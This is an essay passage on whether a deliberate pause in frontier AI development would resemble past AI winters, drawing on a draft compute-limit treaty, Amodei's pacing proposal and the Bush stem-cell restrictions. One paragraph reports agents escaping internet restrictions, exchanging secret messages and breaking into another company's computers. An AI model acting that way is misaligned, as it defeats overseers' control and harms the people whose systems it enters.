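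*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would put such a prohibition into effect. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join or face pressure such as sanctions. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly four times the upper limit.

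To enforce these limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and put every large group of them under inspection. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

The treaty also restricts research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today (3^4.2 is about 100). Developers could then reach the forbidden level without asking for approval.

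People could keep using existing models and could develop AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. Governments would lift the restrictions when several conditions held, including years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

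The proposals of 2026 followed an incident involving OpenAI agents. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), US Senator Bernie Sanders describes how more than 1,000 of them got round restrictions that should have kept them off the internet, exchanged secret messages and broke into another company's computers. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that later that month Sanders and other lawmakers introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A permanent ban has no date or condition for ending it, though a later Congress could repeal it.

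Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew a much milder conclusion from the same incident. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes "pacing", in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), suggests legal speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

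Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares slowing AI development a little to driving a little slower near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. The lower speed does not help a driver who cannot see the edge, so Häggström wants a full pause. Amodei includes a full pause among the agreements that governments might reach, but ranks it as the hardest. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Amodei thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses would be easiest, followed by tests before release and then a speed limit on self-improvement.

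A wait of a few weeks has little in common with an AI winter, but the comparison matters for the longer halts that Sanders, Scher and colleagues, and the signatories of the 2025 appeal want.

### Cause, means, reach, demand and ending

| Feature | AI winters | Deliberate pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Mostly disappointment with results | Fear of what more capable AI could do |
| Means | Funders and customers withdrew money | Governments prohibit some training and research |
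| Reach | Some countries, laboratories and methods | All leading developers, and every country in the strictest plans |
| Demand meanwhile | Low, especially from companies | Probably still high |
| Ending | A funder or buyer came back, often because of a rival | A date, a set condition, or no planned end |

Senator distinguishes three ways in which a technology boom can end. In "disillusionment" the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, in "realism" people gradually learn what it is good for, and in "explosion" it meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Senator puts the AI winters under disillusionment. People who want a pause are worried about explosion, so a pause would stop the field when it was moving fastest. Each year of delay would prevent more progress than a year of winter did, even if researchers lost none of their knowledge.

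A deliberate pause would also prohibit research rather than defund it. In the 1970s the SRC withdrew money but left everyone free to do the research, and some, such as Gregory, continued with support from other bodies. A prohibition would prevent this, but researchers could keep their salaries. A company could move them to safety work or to improving existing products, and call them back later.

Whether companies could afford to keep their teams together during a pause depends on demand. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a sceptical blogger quotes Anthropic's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The blogger thinks a pause would suit the company because its billions of dollars in revenue would continue. If so, that is a reason to suspect Anthropic's motives, but the revenue could also keep teams together, which a winter could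 not do. In the expert-systems bust, companies such as Teknowledge laid people off because they had lost their customers.

The longer a pause lasted, the less likely companies would be to keep their research teams ready to resume. A company can keep a team waiting for six months, but it has little reason to pay hundreds of specialists for 20 years while governments forbid their work. Investors who had paid for faster progress might leave even sooner.

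### Stored models and automated research

Much of the knowledge that survived the winters was preserved in textbooks, programming languages and people. AI developers can now also preserve it in trained models, which are files of numbers that a company can copy exactly and run years later on any suitable computer. ELIZA's restorers had to fill gaps in an old printout, but a complete copy of a modern model would work as well in 2046 as it does today, provided someone also kept the software that runs it.

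Copies of very capable models are already widespread. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed ones. Breaking up one laboratory, as the SRC in effect did at Edinburgh, would therefore destroy very little of what AI can do now.

Training a better model takes skills that the file does not contain. Engineers must keep thousands of chips working together, choose the data and notice early when a run is going wrong. Some of this knowledge is in papers, but companies keep a lot of it secret, and some is tacit knowledge of the kind Fleck described. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict. Such a small group makes the ban easier to police, but one generation of retirements could remove most of the people with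 direct experience.

AI itself might fill some of the gap. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the people it tested.

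Britain had money for AI in 1983 but too few specialists. After a modern pause, developers could start thousands of copies of a stored model on the first day, with its skills intact. The model's knowledge would stop at the end of its training, but this matters less if research has stood still. METR's longest tasks have answers that evaluators can check, so success on them may not show that a model can choose a promising line of research, which often has no such answer. Stored models would probably speed up a restart considerably but not remove the need for experienced people.

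The same abilities complicate a pause. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research. After that, they argue, governments would need more invasive measures, because they would have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. If Amodei's account of 2026 is right, such an AI is close or already exists.

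A long research ban could also stop the ordinary teaching and use that preserved Prolog and search methods during the winters. Work on permitted AI, such as self-driving cars, would preserve many skills, but the treaty is designed to stop research on more general methods. The field would therefore probably lose less know-how in a short halt to large training runs than it did in the winters, but it could lose more in a research ban lasting decades.

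### What two winters can show

Even if a pause resembled a winter more closely, two winters would be weak evidence that research recovers. AI recovered after both, but if the chance of recovery were only one in two, that would still happen a quarter of the time. Counting Britain and the United States separately adds little, because they shared ideas, computers and a fear of Japan. The sample is also biased toward recovery. AI winters interest people because AI later became important, and a field that never recovered from its cuts would attract few historians.

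Many of the cuts, including those Jack Schwartz made at DARPA, followed poor results. A field that had already stalled would have moved slowly even with a full budget, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make winters look more harmful than they were. A deliberate pause could still be harmful, because it would interrupt research that was going well.

Other budget cuts happened at the same time, including the American deficit cuts of 1986 and Britain's public spending cuts after the oil crisis of the mid-1970s. Comparing AI with other branches of computing removes the effect of general cuts only if they affected every branch equally, and the 1986 cuts did not.

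Researchers who move can also distort comparisons between laboratories. Suppose two laboratories have 20 researchers each, one loses its grant, and five of its people join the other. The first now has 15 researchers and the second 25. Treating the second as an unaffected comparison gives a gap of ten, twice the first laboratory's real loss, while the field has lost nobody. Many of Edinburgh's researchers moved to other AI groups in this way. Under a worldwide pause, no other laboratory would have been continuing the same work, so the winters cannot show how many would have left research altogether.

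### Deliberate restrictions in biology

Biologists have more experience than AI researchers of halting research because of its dangers. In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists replaced the halt with safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted that halt in December 2017, once it had a new review process.

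The American limits on stem cell research were also deliberate, although the objection to the research was moral, and economists have measured their effect. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, with support from the biotechnology company Geron. The work was controversial because it destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Companies, charities and states could still fund research on any line.

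Bush's stem cell policy is a cleaner natural experiment than either AI winter. It surprised many scientists, and it did not follow poor results, since the journal *Science* had hailed Thomson's work as a breakthrough of the year. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the papers that cited 16 important early articles on human embryonic stem cells. For comparison, they used 51 articles on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. Both fields took off in the United States in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells.

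Furman and colleagues compared American papers with foreign ones, before and after the policy, in both stem cell research and RNA interference. As an example with invented numbers, suppose American stem cell papers rise to 1.2 times their old number while foreign ones double. Relative to foreign output, American output has then fallen to 0.6 of its earlier level (1.2 ÷ 2). Suppose that in RNA interference American papers rise to 1.8 times their old number while foreign ones again double, which gives 0.9. If stem cell research had followed the same pattern, its figure would also have been 0.9. American stem cell output is therefore two-thirds of what it would have been (0.6 ÷ 0.9), a shortfall of 33 percent.

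The real shortfall was 35 to 40 percent, and most of it came between 2001 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 American research recovered relative to the rest of the world. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost all of the loss, and those with foreign partners were less affected than those without.

The recovery took effort. Few of the approved cell lines were useful for treating patients, because most contained mouse cells. Researchers who wanted to use new lines while keeping federal grants had to set up physically separate laboratories. Harvard and other leading institutions raised private money for this, and private funding seems to have roughly matched federal funding.

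State governments helped later. In 2004, California set aside $3 billion over ten years, and *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* estimates that it then produced 20 percent more stem cell publications than a comparison state. But no state awarded money for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, so private donors and foreign partners probably explain more of the early recovery.

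The estimate compares the United States with other countries. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their commitment to stem cells, so part of the American shortfall may reflect faster growth elsewhere. Because the estimate relies on citations to early articles, it also misses research that started in a completely new direction. And the policy was more generous in one respect than what came before it, because no earlier administration had funded research on human embryonic stem cells. It was a shock because it fell short of what scientists had come to expect in 2000, when the outgoing Clinton administration invited them to apply for grants.

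This recovery also differs from a restart because American research caught up before President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009. Furman and colleagues measured how well scientists could work around a partial restriction, and found that those with money and contacts did so within about three years. These scientists used private funding and partners in other countries, which a treaty like that of Scher and colleagues is meant to block.

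### Could developers resume?

Lifland's plan depends on being able to reverse a pause. The United States would pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate for an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and Katja Grace both doubt that a stop would last very long, Lifland because of the state of the race with China and Grace because of AI's value to later generations. The winters give both arguments some support, though neither argument depends on them.

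After ten lean years, Edinburgh's AI department still had people who could lead its expansion, and a short pause should do less damage than those years did. Tham and colleagues found that interrupted medical grants did not drive people out of laboratories with several large grants. An AI company that could still sell access to its existing models during a pause would be in a similar position.

Speed is a problem for Lifland's fallback, however. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. DARPA's basic AI budget recovered fastest after the winters, and even that took about four years. Modern companies could surely restart faster, since they would still have their chips and staff, and nobody was in a hurry after the winters. But the winters contain no example of a field stopping and regaining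 full speed within months.

Resuming would also be politically awkward. Disappointment with AI faded when neural networks began to win contests and improve products. A government that had paused research because AI was dangerous would have to restart it while the danger was just as great, on the grounds that negotiations had failed. The history of the winters is fairly good evidence that the ability to do AI research would survive a pause of several years, but much weaker evidence about whether a frightened government would choose to resume.

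### Would a pause hold?

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and adds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. President Donald Trump has also resisted a slowdown. These points concern present-day politics, but the winters could provide historical evidence that a pause is infeasible. Whenever one funder stopped, somebody else continued. IBM kept working on speech recognition, and South Korea continued research across AI. American stem cell researchers also kept going despite an explicit government policy.

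However, nobody was trying to stop IBM or South Korea. Their work shows that a cut in one budget does not spread everywhere by itself, but it does not show that enforcement fails. AI research was also much harder to detect then, since even the neural network demonstrations of 1986 ran on small computers. The largest models now need thousands of expensive chips that few companies can make. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) argues on these grounds that governments can stop AI if they target the chips.

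Krueger's approach works best against large training runs. Research on algorithms needs fewer chips and is easier to hide, so it is more like the neural network research of the 1970s. Scher and colleagues would police it with interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Stem cell researchers thought the federal limits were mistaken and looked for legal ways around them, and some AI researchers would surely do the same. Others would welcome the rules, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest. Some of them might report colleagues who broke an agreement, which the SRC never needed researchers to do.

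Governments planning a pause would also have to decide what to do with existing chips. Scher and colleagues would keep them, under inspection, so that people could go on using current AI. But a country that left the treaty could then try to build superintelligence before others had time to react. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them would make the pause harder to break, because such a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. It would also make the pause harder to reverse, because everyone else would need about as long to restart once the pause was no longer needed.

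### Could a pause become a long freeze?

The LessWrong writer wolajacy draws on the winters most directly in this debate, and expects a pause to bring on another one by scaring off investors. Senator's similar worry is that companies racing one another might release AI carelessly and cause a disaster, which would "almost certainly" lead to onerous, overly broad regulation and dry up research funding. Senator studied the expert-systems bust in detail but blames that winter on disillusionment, so the warning about regulation is not based on what happened in the 1980s.

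A freeze under a treaty could last longer than a winter because any one funder can end a winter by returning, while a treaty gives each leading member a veto over restarting. Suppose AI has ten possible funders, and each has a 10 percent chance of returning in any given year. The chance that at least one returns that year is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If instead two governments must both agree to a restart, and each has a 10 percent chance of favouring one in a given year, the chance is 1 percent. Real governments see the same evidence and watch each other, so their decisions would not be independent and the true difference would be smaller.

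The conditions for ending a pause may also be hard to meet. The 2025 appeal included no test for scientific consensus or public support. Scher and colleagues want a record of solving alignment problems, but researchers may not be able to build one while they can study only weak models. Amodei makes a related point about pausing in 2023, when models were so limited that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but thinks current models are far more informative. A pause that began now would therefore give safety researchers much more to work with than one in 2023, though perhaps not enough to show that superintelligence would be safe.

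To show that such restraint is possible, the institute's 2023 letter named four earlier cases in which society had "hit pause": human cloning, changes to the human germline (genes that children inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics. Of the four, only gain-of-function research had a pause that the authorities planned to end and did end. Few people want eugenics to resume. These precedents are encouraging for supporters of a permanent ban, but they give anyone who wants a temporary halt reason to worry that it might not end.

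Far more people want AI than want human cloning, and they already use it every day. Three halts in biology met organised pressure from researchers to continue their work. The halt on recombinant DNA lasted less than a year, the one on gain-of-function research about three years, and the one on stem cells under eight. All three were much narrower than a worldwide AI pause, but they suggest that demand from researchers and the public tends to shorten restrictions. Scher and colleagues worry more about a pause ending too soon. They expect that leaders might suspect a secret project elsewhere and then consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

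The British winter ended mainly because Britain feared falling behind Japan. A pause treaty with good inspections would remove that kind of fear. If the inspections were poor, the fear would return and the pause would probably collapse. A successful pause would therefore need some way to end other than rivalry.

One remedy is to make a pause expire unless governments renew it. In the example with two governments, each has a 90 percent chance of wanting to continue in any given year. If both must vote to renew, the pause has an 81 percent chance of surviving the year and a 19 percent chance of ending, compared with a 1 percent chance of ending if both must vote to stop it. The six-month letter came closest to this design. The 2025 appeal and the treaty have the opposite default because their supporters consider restarting too early much more dangerous than restarting too late.
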